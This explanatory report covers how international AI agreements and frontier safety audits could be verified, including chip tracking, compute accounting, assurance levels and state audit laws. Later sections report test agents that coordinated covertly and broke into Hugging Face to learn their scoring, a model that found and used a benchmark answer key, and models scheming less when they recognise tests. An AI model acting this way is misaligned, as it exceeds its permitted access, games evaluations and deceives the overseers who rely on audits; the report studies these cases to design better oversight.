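An honest re-run will not produce exactly the same weights. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains that chips may add the same numbers in a different order, and the rounding differences build up over millions of steps. Inspectors therefore cannot rely on comparing hashes and have to accept any result that is close enough. They have to choose that tolerance carefully, because researchers have already constructed false records that passed an early version of the test. The developer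 will also refuse to hand over its weights and data, so the re-runs have to take place in a "trusted cluster", a small data centre that both sides have secured and that releases only a short answer.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes linking the training record to the chips. Software built into each chip would pause the chip at random moments, on average once every ten days, and store a hash of the weights in its memory. When inspectors later examined the chip, the developer would have to produce a training record that leads to those weights. A company could tamper with the chip to prevent this, but most ways of tampering leave visible physical damage.

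The inspectors need to examine only a sample of the chips. By Shavit's figures, a run of 10^25 FLOP completed in 30 days would occupy about 3.8% of a company's 100,000 H100s, and 95% of those chips would hold at least one snapshot. Each randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 3.6% chance of providing evidence, and examining 63 chips a month gives a 90% chance of finding some. For a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, five chips a month are enough.

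Shavit calculated the staff needed to monitor ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, catching runs of 10^25 FLOP would take about 232 inspectors, compared with 280 at the IAEA in 2021. *How to Catch a GPU* puts the number of chips produced so far at 20.2 million, which would double the number of inspectors if the chips were equally fast, but the organisation would still be small by international standards.

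The problem with this calculation is its assumptions. The detection rate applies only to runs that reach at least twice the threshold, because a snapshot taken before a run crosses the threshold doesn't prove a violation. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features, and the chip's software cannot reliably tell AI training from other work such as climate modelling, so Shavit would exempt some chips at first. He also assumes that the most capable models will continue to need large numbers of specialised chips. Most importantly, the scheme depends on a reliable test for false training records, which he leaves as an open problem.

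### Evidence from chips, cables and power meters

Besides snapshots, chips could produce signed statements about what they computed. Some chips on sale can already do this, and can also be restricted to running approved system software. Baker and colleagues doubt that these features would withstand a government that has the chips in its own buildings, since researchers with small budgets have broken similar protections. At the price they use, replacing four million H100s with more secure chips would cost about 120 billion dollars.

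Separate devices such as network taps, which copy traffic between machines, avoid some of this cost. Machines that train a model together exchange large amounts of data at regular intervals, so a tap could reveal a job that doesn't match the declaration. The strongest taps would require manufacturers to redesign the equipment closest to the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that records all traffic entering and leaving a cluster, but the design is still schematic.

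Scher and Thiergart, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favour limiting the connections between chips. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything outside. The groups could answer customers' questions in text but could not efficiently share one large training run. Inspectors could check the connections with cameras and visits, without seeing any code. However, the limits might prevent honest operators from offering services that move a lot of data, such as video generation.

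Scher and Thiergart also estimated how long several methods would take to develop and introduce.

| Method | Estimate in 2024 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chip owners and locations | Under 1 year | Finding chips that companies have already sold |
| Inspectors counting chips at declared sites | Under 1 year | Consent of the host state |
| Shared monitoring of gates and perimeters | Under 2 years | Permanent access for foreign monitors |
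| Tamper-evident chips and packaging | 1 to 5 years | Reveals tampering but does not prevent it |
| Location checks by signal timing | 2 to 4 years | Theft of the chip's secret key |
| Secure processor beside each chip | 2 to 3 years, with installation | Both sides have to trust the design |

These estimates assume strong political will, which most of the methods do not yet have, so the estimated time has not begun to run for them. Scher and Thiergart imagine a government prepared to spend billions on deception, and they want verification to make a prohibited run take more than a hundred times as long. Most of the methods they reviewed need years of research, but they argue that more intrusive access can often replace missing technology. Two governments willing to let each other's inspectors live beside their data centres could therefore start verification sooner than two that insist on remote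 checks.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, reaches the most optimistic conclusion. The report, led by researchers at the University of Oxford, finds that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. That estimate depends on a large research and construction programme. One approach would need simple verification devices in data centres and a shared facility for confidential checks. The report assumes that developers can train across many sites with little loss, that algorithms improve rapidly, and that the agreement covers even secret military and intelligence work. Verification would be easier if these assumptions prove too pessimistic.

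Researchers have since tested some of the components. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines quick fingerprints of a model's behaviour with occasional re-runs, and can also establish whether a particular text was in the training data. The method worked on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters and required little extra effort from the trainer. The 500-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples is 250 times as large as the largest of these. *OVIG* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for companies that pay someone else to train a model, in which the provider receives payment only if every randomly chosen interval passes.

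Power monitoring now looks more promising than it did in 2024, when Scher and Thiergart suspected that a developer could make training look like ordinary use by slowing it down by about 20%. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports a detector that looks for the regular rhythm of training steps and catches most disguised runs within a day. With the best disguise, about one run in seven was still undetected after a day, but training an equally good model took 93% more compute. That would be very expensive for a company, but a government might accept it, since nearly doubling the compute is a much smaller obstacle than the hundredfold delay that Scher and Thiergart want.

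Other parts exist only as proposals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no prototype of a system in which chips start a large run only after several parties have signed their approval. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* reports that neither statistical re-run checks nor hardware-based proof of training yet exists at frontier scale. At a declared site today, inspectors could count chips, read logs and electricity meters, and question the staff, but they would have to take much of the rest on trust.

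### Clues to undeclared runs

An undeclared run leaves no training record to check, so investigators have to look for traces of the chips, the building, the people or the finished model.

Chip sales records are the most systematic source. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so Scher and Thiergart propose recording each chip when it leaves the factory and every time it is sold after that. *How to Catch a GPU* calculates that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced can already be traced to the company that owns them. Many of the others probably can be too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Sales records cause false alarms when an owner scraps or resells chips without updating the paperwork. Licences can also mislead, because approved chips may not have shipped. The United States had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, but none had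 shipped, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The main limitation of ownership records is that they don't show where a chip is or what it is being used for.

Location checks could fill part of this gap. A server sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with its secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip cannot be more than 1,000 kilometres away. The check can only narrow the chip's location to a region. It produces a false alarm if the chip is switched off or disconnected, and it fails if someone copies the key to another device.

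Electricity use and construction can point to an undeclared site. An H100-class chip needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling. A group of 16,000 chips therefore needs about 22 megawatts, as much as a large factory, but 1,600 need only about 2 megawatts and hardly stand out in an industrial area. Cryptocurrency mines and ordinary data centres cause false alarms, and a site with its own power station may not appear in the grid operator's records.

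Satellite images show new buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, and infrared images show waste heat. But the world has tens of thousands of data centres, and only a small fraction are likely to contain AI chips. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can tell which ones do. Images are also of little help in finding underground sites or chips inside an existing building.

A cloud provider knows who its customer is, how many chips the customer has booked and for how long. The provider usually can't see what the chips are computing, so a large booking for running a finished model for users may look like a training run. A government that relies on cloud providers' reports will also miss companies that own their chips, providers outside the agreement and customers who rent from several providers at once.

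Whistleblowers can report activity that satellites cannot detect. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini, not including most of the people who built and maintained the data centres. They suggest anonymous reporting, financial rewards and regular in-person meetings between staff and inspectors, so that an employer cannot simply block contact. An employee may misunderstand a project or have a grudge, so a single report needs other evidence to support it. Whistleblowing is weakest where a government can use a small, carefully chosen team and punish anyone who talks. If AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people will know about each run.

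The last clue is a released model that is better than its declared compute can explain. Suppose a leading model took 10^26 FLOP to train a year ago. If the compute needed halves every eight months, as assumed earlier, a similar model now needs about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Given the uncertainty in that estimate, a declaration of anywhere from about 2 to 5.5 × 10^25 would be unremarkable. A declaration of 5 × 10^24 would deserve questions, though the developer might have trained the model on a stronger model's outputs or found a better method. This check can't be used on models that are never released, such as those used only by a developer's staff or by soldiers.

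### Runs spread over many sites

Distributed training leaves investigators looking for many small sites instead of one large one, which is partly why Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips rather than data centres. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) treats this as a detection problem that investigators can reduce by combining methods. It compares a buyer who spreads chip purchases over many orders with a money launderer who keeps each deposit below the reporting limit, a pattern that banks and investigators already look for. Spreading out a run also requires more leases, deliveries and technicians, and evidence from one site may lead inspectors to the others. The paper concedes that none of these methods alone would defeat a determined state.

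### The Megaspeed case

The clearest recent test of chip tracking is the case of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* reports on a 2025 New York Times investigation that traced the company to an offshore unit set up in 2023 by a Chinese gaming and cloud firm. The newspaper alleged that Megaspeed had made restricted chips available to Chinese companies or re-exported them to China. Megaspeed spent about $2 billion on Nvidia processors. At the 2025 price of an H100, that would buy about 64,000 chips, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 45 days.

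The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring found signs of possible diversion. According to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), in May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales. In June, American agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed on site and interviewed its chief executive. Nvidia stopped selling to the company that month, and the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce added Megaspeed to its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies, on 23 November 2026, 17 months after the inspection.

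The public still doesn't know whether Megaspeed diverted any chips. The two departments announced no charges against the company when they described the case in November 2026. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia said in December 2025 that its internal review had found no evidence of diversion, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. The finding deserves some weight because Nvidia has the sales records, but it was also reviewing one of its largest customers in the region.

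In this case, chip tracking identified a buyer worth investigating, which is what it does best. The investigators then had unusually good conditions, with one main supplier, a cooperative host government and a visit to the premises. Even so, more than two years of work have produced no public answer. An international body could not count on such conditions in a country that was hiding a training run for its own government.

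The case also shows why knowing a chip's location is not enough. Megaspeed rents computing power to Chinese technology firms, and UA.News, citing the Financial Times, reports that Alibaba is its largest customer. A customer in China can use chips in another country remotely, even when every chip is at its declared address. American controls had focused on shipments, which left a gap for this kind of rental.

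The Commerce Department addressed the gap with an interim rule on 16 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, the rule targets companies that are based, or have a parent company based, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. It requires export licences when a supplier knows that a data centre, or a linked group of them, will provide computing capacity above 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100-class chip scores about 16,000, so the limit is about 750 chips, which could complete a run of just under 10^25 FLOP in a year. The rule applies at roughly the scale of the European threshold, but it depends on what the supplier knows about its customers.

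The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements. Nvidia has announced that some overseas cloud providers must verify the location of its chips, and members of Congress want to add further chip controls to the annual defence bill. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that prosecutors have charged 17 people in six other investigations into alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars.

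### What inspectors could detect today

The table assumes a six-month run on H100-class chips at 40% utilisation. The last two columns are rough judgements, because there is no known trial of these methods against a government trying to deceive inspectors.

| Size of run | Chips needed | Share of a 100,000-chip site's output | Hidden among declared work | At an undeclared site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
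| 10^24 FLOP | 160 | 0.2% | Too small for compute accounting | Only an informant is likely to reveal it |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,600 | 2% | Within the error of the accounts | Sales records or an informant might reveal it |
| 10^26 FLOP | 16,000 | 16% | Likely to show at this site, but not at a company with a million chips | May attract attention, but nobody can rule it out |
| 10^27 FLOP | 160,000 | More than the site can produce | Likely to show even at a company with a million chips | Hard to conceal in one place |

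Experts disagree most about whether undeclared sites can be found. Scher and Thiergart think searches may find data centres with more than about 50,000 chips, but they would not base an agreement on this. *How to Catch a GPU* says a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but that we can't be fully confident none exists. It estimates that about a million chips are unaccounted for. This puts only a loose limit on the size of a hidden cluster, since about 8,000 H100s can complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in a year.

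Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear, although they think states could introduce these methods soonest. Both groups may be right about different countries, because an engineer in California risks much less by talking than one in a secret government laboratory.

The proposals largely agree that more research is needed, but they are not independent. Scher also contributed to the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage contributed to both that report and the RAND paper.

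How much certainty an agreement needs is partly a political question. Scher and Thiergart's hundredfold delay makes sense if a single hidden run could be catastrophic. Shavit is more willing to accept gaps, arguing that a run less than twice the permitted size may bring only a modest gain in capability, and that very strict verification in arms control has sometimes made states less likely to comply.

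## Safety audits and the accreditation of auditors

Compute accounts and partial re-runs can confirm how a developer trained a model, but not whether the model would help someone attack a power grid or whether managers followed the company's own safety rules. Auditors try to answer both questions from inside the company. Illinois will require independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, but governments are still working out who is fit to conduct them.

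### An audit from start to finish

In the process that Brundage and colleagues propose, a company that wants an audit before releasing a model first signs a contract with the auditor that sets the scope. The scope can include deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, theft of weights or user data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. A narrow scope is the easiest way for a company to get a good result without being safe. For example, if the contract covers only the public version of the model, the auditor never examines the less restricted version that the company's engineers use.

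The auditor also needs a standard to measure the company against. The company's own safety policy is the easiest to apply, but the company can write it vaguely. Laws and industry practice are alternatives. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no generally accepted set of criteria is detailed enough for frontier AI. The AI Evaluator Forum, which evaluation organisations founded in December 2025, has published a first standard, AEF-1. It covers the terms of an evaluation, such as disclosing who carried it out, what access they had and what they were not allowed to publish.

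Auditors can have different levels of access to the model. With black-box access, the auditor can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, and white-box access covers everything, including the weights. Even a basic audit should include tests of the model with its safety filters switched off, because someone who steals the model or a clever user may get past them. The auditor also reads incident reports, minutes of release decisions and records of how the company allocated its chips, and interviews staff about anything the documents leave unclear.

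Companies can protect their secrets by making auditors work on the premises or on monitored laptops, or by showing the most sensitive files to only part of the audit team. Auditors also have to keep their test questions secret, since a company that sees them can train its model to pass. The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have tried software that hides each side's material from the other, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

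Before testing starts, the auditor writes down the questions, the measurements and what would count as a failure, so that it isn't tempted to choose the criteria after seeing the results. It then runs its own tests, repeats some of the company's, attacks the safeguards and checks that the model it is testing is the one customers will get. To examine how the company follows its own procedures, the auditor might compare the official checklist for one release decision with what the staff say happened.

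The company sees the draft findings and can correct factual errors or add evidence, and the auditor records the company's objections. The company can also fix a fault before publication and ask for a new test, for example if the auditor finds that a safeguard fails in long conversations. Disputes they cannot settle go to arbitration. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

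The final report gives the scope of the audit, the level of assurance, and the conclusions, with reasons. The board and, in some cases, the regulator get the full text. The public gets a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair.

An audit of a frontier model can become out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues would therefore tie each conclusion to conditions such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the model. If one of these changes materially, the conclusion is suspended until someone reviews it. For example, if the company retrains the model two weeks after release to make it better at programming, the auditor's finding on cyberattacks no longer holds, though the finding on how the board makes decisions may remain valid for another six months. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to require a new review.

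### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits with the same conclusion can deserve very different amounts of trust, so *Frontier AI Auditing* sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box, with filters off if needed, and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | Achievable, with early pilots complete | $300,000 to $600,000 |
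| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Gray-box, samples of training logs, full safety documents, interviews | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box for all models, training data, continuous monitoring, any decision or process | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
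| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware inspection and short-notice visits | Entirely new methods of evasion | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence it has gathered itself and can catch a company that reports only its favourable test results, but the auditor still assumes that the parts it sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving it. An AAL-3 audit should uncover most concealment. An AAL-4 audit is meant to hold up even if a rich and determined organisation tries to cheat, and Brundage and colleagues think an agreement between the United States and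 China might need it.

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The two higher levels were not feasible when they wrote, and the dates they give for reaching them depend on large investments starting quickly. Early 2027 looks optimistic for AAL-3, which needs compute accounting and proof-of-training methods that do not yet work at frontier scale.

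Money is probably not the main obstacle, though the cost figures are loose estimates. At 600,000 dollars, an AAL-1 audit costs less than 0.5% of the 139 million dollar compute bill for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Skilled people are much scarcer. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR, one of the best-known evaluation non-profits, had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which specialises in deception by models, had 15 to 20. Some of the paper's authors work for these two organisations, which would gain business from its recommendations.

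The shortage is worse outside the English-speaking world. All eight founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum are in the United States or Britain, and Brundage and colleagues knew of no Chinese model that outsiders had tested before release.

### Who checks the auditor

Buyers of audits cannot easily tell a good auditor from a bad one, because both produce a reassuring report when the company is safe. Accreditation is supposed to solve this. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with further endorsements in fields such as biosecurity, information security and dangerous-capability testing. Organisations would qualify through their trained staff and internal quality controls. People without accreditation could still do technical work on an audit under supervision, which would let academics take part before the profession has grown.

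The proposed rules on conflicts of interest have to allow for a small field in which many experts own shares in AI companies. A lead auditor could not hold a direct stake in the company being audited, and other team members would have to disclose theirs. People moving between an AI company and an audit firm would face a waiting period. If a long wait would exclude too many experts, a recent employee could work on a narrow technical question as a subcontractor. This exception could be abused if a respectable lead auditor lent their name to an audit that a subcontractor actually carried out. Requiring the lead auditor to sign the findings personally would help, and there is evidence from financial auditing that signatures improve results.

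An oversight body would inspect the auditors' work, for instance by having a second firm repeat an audit with the same access. It could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting more than one government appoint and remove board members, so that the body is credible in several countries. They also want many board members to come from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

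International standards already set many of the general rules for accrediting auditors. ISO/IEC 17011 requires accreditation bodies to be impartial, assess the competence of the organisations they approve, reassess them at least every five years and have procedures for suspending or withdrawing approval. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers organisations that certify management systems, meaning a company's policies and procedures for running some part of its business. ISO/IEC 42001 is the management-system standard for AI. Since 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 has set extra requirements for those who audit against it, including knowledge of AI and enough time for the audit.

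These standards do not specify how dangerous a model may be, which tests an auditor should run or whether the auditor has access to the weights. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 confirms that a company has a working system for managing its AI risks. The company could follow that system faithfully and still release a model that most outside experts would consider dangerous. A frontier scheme could use the existing rules on impartiality and withdrawal but would need its own technical requirements.

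### What the laws require

Illinois has the only American statute with a general duty to undergo audits. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, neither California nor New York has an equivalent. California has instead legislated on auditors, and Congress has not decided.

| Arrangement | Must developers have an audit? | Who may carry it out | Status in December 2026 |
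|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly for large frontier developers | A competent third party that the developer chooses | Enacted, audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | No | Organisations that the state designates for their expertise | Enacted, state must act by 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No | Only registered auditors, for the audits it covers | Enacted, registry by 2029 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Under revision | Independent verification organisations | Not passed |
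| White House Accord | Voluntary promise of an external auditor | An external auditor | Signed, unenforceable |

The text published by the Illinois General Assembly requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year. The requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first meets the compute and revenue thresholds, whichever is later. The auditor must have relevant experience, including employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result of the audit.

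The company must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it has published in redacted form. It can forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the work to be done on its premises. The report, signed by the lead auditor, must describe any material failure to comply, assess the company's internal controls, and list everyone involved and any conflicts of interest they have. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

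The auditor's main task is to decide whether the company has substantially complied with the duties in that section of the law. Those duties include publishing a safety framework and following it, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The law does not expressly give the auditor access to the model, though an auditor could argue that testing the model is reasonably necessary. On the scale used in *Frontier AI Auditing*, the documents and controls an Illinois auditor sees resemble parts of AAL-2, but the law guarantees less technical access than even AAL-1.

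Illinois also relies on "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which hardly exist yet for frontier models. Its audit provisions do not require the state to approve the auditor beforehand. The developer makes the redactions and must describe and justify them. Even the copy that the state's emergency agency and Attorney General can request may be redacted. It would help if the auditor also stated that the redactions were reasonable, as METR has done for a developer's safety document.

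Latham & Watkins report that only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties, which are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The cap for a first violation is about the price of an AAL-2 audit. For companies with billions in revenue, bad publicity is probably a stronger incentive to comply than the penalties.

California's two laws fill part of the gap in the Illinois model. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to act on the selection and regulation of "independent verification organizations", according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). To be designated, an organisation must demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing assessment methods. It then reports annually to the agency and the legislature. According to a California State Senate press release, the framework is voluntary and these organisations must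 remain independent of the companies they assess.

A voluntary scheme needs to reward developers for joining. Under an early draft of SB 813, courts hearing injury lawsuits would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care. The legislature dropped this presumption. It would have attracted developers, but it would also have made a poor audit much more harmful, because an injured person would have had to rebut the presumption in court.

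AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits covered by the law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Auditors must give the client a signed report and avoid interests that would impair their independence. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules and refer the case to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of these requirements because they have their own board.

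Registration under AB 1405 makes it possible to identify and remove a bad auditor, but the legislative summary mentions no examination of technical competence. That makes it a weaker check than accreditation. The rules on auditors going to work for their clients also became looser as the bill went through the legislature. An earlier version barred an auditor from working for the client for 12 months after the audit. The summary of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such work while the audit is under way.

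In Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would also use independent verification organisations. By 1 December 2026, the Democrat Lori Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict. It would also require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop new models with very little human work. This trigger is useful because such work happens inside a company and may never lead to a product. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

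A second federal proposal is at an even earlier stage, as its sponsors have not yet introduced a bill. On 19 November 2026, three House members from both parties published an outline of a SAFE AI Act that would include civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model. One of them, Celeste Maloy, says it "brings in an outside set of eyes", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

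Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to independent outside evaluations if they can find qualified assessors. Brundage and colleagues note that Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026.

### The White House Accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reports that the Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, whereas Illinois lets its Attorney General sue a company that skips an audit. But the Accord includes most of the leading American developers, and a company that has promised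 the president an external auditor will find it harder to oppose a law requiring one.

Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Anthropic committed to hosting them, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for an extended period and can see decisions as they happen, whereas an annual auditor may have to reconstruct from emails why managers released a model months earlier.

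The host can end the arrangement, and an evaluator who has shared an office with the safety team for a year may start to see problems the way the team does. Both risks would be smaller if an accreditation body appointed the evaluators, rotated them and received their reports directly.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach

The best recent example of outside examination is a short independent investigation that METR published in August 2026, after an accident. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

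METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying more to understand how the test's scoring program worked than to steal the answers. If they had only been trying to steal the answers, better protection of the answer file might have been enough, but agents that will break into another company to learn how they are scored need much stronger containment.

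An ordinary capability test would not have produced these findings, because a score does not show how hundreds of agents organised themselves. The investigation also gave the public an account from someone other than the company responsible.

However, METR needed OpenAI's help to do the work. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), it used about 400,000 dollars in free credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as the attackers. The credits were worth about as much as a complete AAL-1 audit costs. Brundage and colleagues think companies should supply the computing that an audit needs, so accepting the credits was not improper in itself. But an investigator who can't afford to repeat the work without the company's support is in a weak position if the company disputes the findings.

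A related model may overlook the same things as the agents or read their messages too charitably. An investigator could check for this by having people, or a model from another developer, read a random sample of the same messages. The finding about motives also calls for more caution than the message counts, because an agent's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what caused its behaviour.

METR investigated one incident after it had become public. It did not audit OpenAI's safety practices as a whole, and the Illinois law would require a different kind of report. Auditors will run similar tests themselves, so an audit contract should specify how the auditor will contain the agents and who pays if they get out.

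### Models that recognise a test

An auditor wants to learn how a model will behave with customers, but can directly observe only its behaviour in an audit, which may be different. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects recent evidence that models can recognise a test and sometimes change their behaviour as a result.

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research. The questions were too specific and had too many conditions to come from an ordinary user. The model found the answer key and used it. Anthropic also looked inside a model for patterns associated with recognising a test, and found them in about 26% of the problems in a well-known set of programming tasks and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

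These figures show that models recognise tests, but recognition may not change their behaviour. Experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research on covert misbehaviour provide stronger evidence that it does. The model misbehaved more when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and less when they added reasoning about being in a test. They had also trained models to stop scheming, which means covertly pursuing their own goals. The training reduced covert behaviour but made the models more aware of their situation, so part of the apparent improvement may have come from models noticing the test.

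Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential (ED) as the gap between the two settings:

ED = rate of a behaviour in test-like settings − rate in ordinary use

Suppose an auditor observes scheming in 5% of test runs and the standard allows 10%, so the model seems to pass. If other evidence shows that scheming is 20 percentage points less common in tests than in ordinary use, then ED is −20 points and the real rate is 5 − (−20) = 25%, well above the 10% limit.

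If an audit reports only an average rate of misbehaviour, more testing of the same kind does not show how a model's behaviour differs between settings. One model might never misbehave in test-like settings and always misbehave in ordinary ones, while another misbehaves half the time in both. If each model is tested equally often in the two settings, both score 50%. The auditor has to report the results for each setting separately to tell the models apart.

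An auditor needs many test runs to detect rare misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 runs, the auditor needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, no number of recognisable tests will reveal the problem.

The problem affects some audit conclusions much more than others. A model that writes a working cyberattack during an audit can write one, whether or not it knew it was being tested. Estimates of how often a model flatters its users become less precise. The most vulnerable claims are that a behaviour the model has reason to hide, such as deception or deliberate underperformance, stays below some limit. The problem also weakens the earlier reassurance that a model which fails a dangerous task in a test is probably unable to do it.

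As a remedy, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose an audit protocol called TRACE. The auditor gives the model the same tasks in settings that look like a test and in settings that look like normal work, and measures how its behaviour differs. The auditor also examines whether the model mentions being tested, whether its internals show signs that it recognises the test, and which cues change its behaviour. The protocol produces a narrower safety claim that states the conditions under which it holds. Outsiders can compare behaviour without seeing the weights, but looking for internal signs requires the deeper access granted at the higher assurance levels.

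TRACE is still a proposal. Its inventors have applied it to only three past incidents, and they do not claim that it stops models from adapting. Some tasks also have no realistic equivalent in ordinary use, so the auditor has nothing to compare the test with. Under TRACE, the auditor would then record the claim's validity as unknown.

Monitoring after release can supply some of the missing evidence, though by then customers have the model. An auditor can also rely more on the company's controls. If the model has no permission to reach the servers that hold its weights, an auditor can check the permission settings without depending on the model's good behaviour. A capable model might still get around the restriction, as the agents in the Hugging Face case did, so the controls need testing too.

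### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Developers usually choose their outside evaluators and negotiate the terms. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may lose the next contract and access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues warn of a return to the rubber-stamping seen in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. An evaluator's bias need not be conscious, since a firm that depends on one client for a third of its income has good reasons to give that client the benefit of the doubt.

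Illinois forbids making an auditor's pay depend on the result, but a company can still replace an auditor whose findings it dislikes. Standard contracts and published reasons for dismissing an auditor would make this harder to do quietly. Other industries often also limit how much of an auditor's annual fees can come from a single client, usually to 10 or 15%. This would not work well in frontier AI because there are too few companies to audit. If all clients pay the same, a specialised auditor needs at least seven clients to stay below 15%, and Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten frontier companies in the United States. Large accounting firms could easily meet the limit because they have other business, but they have less experience testing dangerous models.

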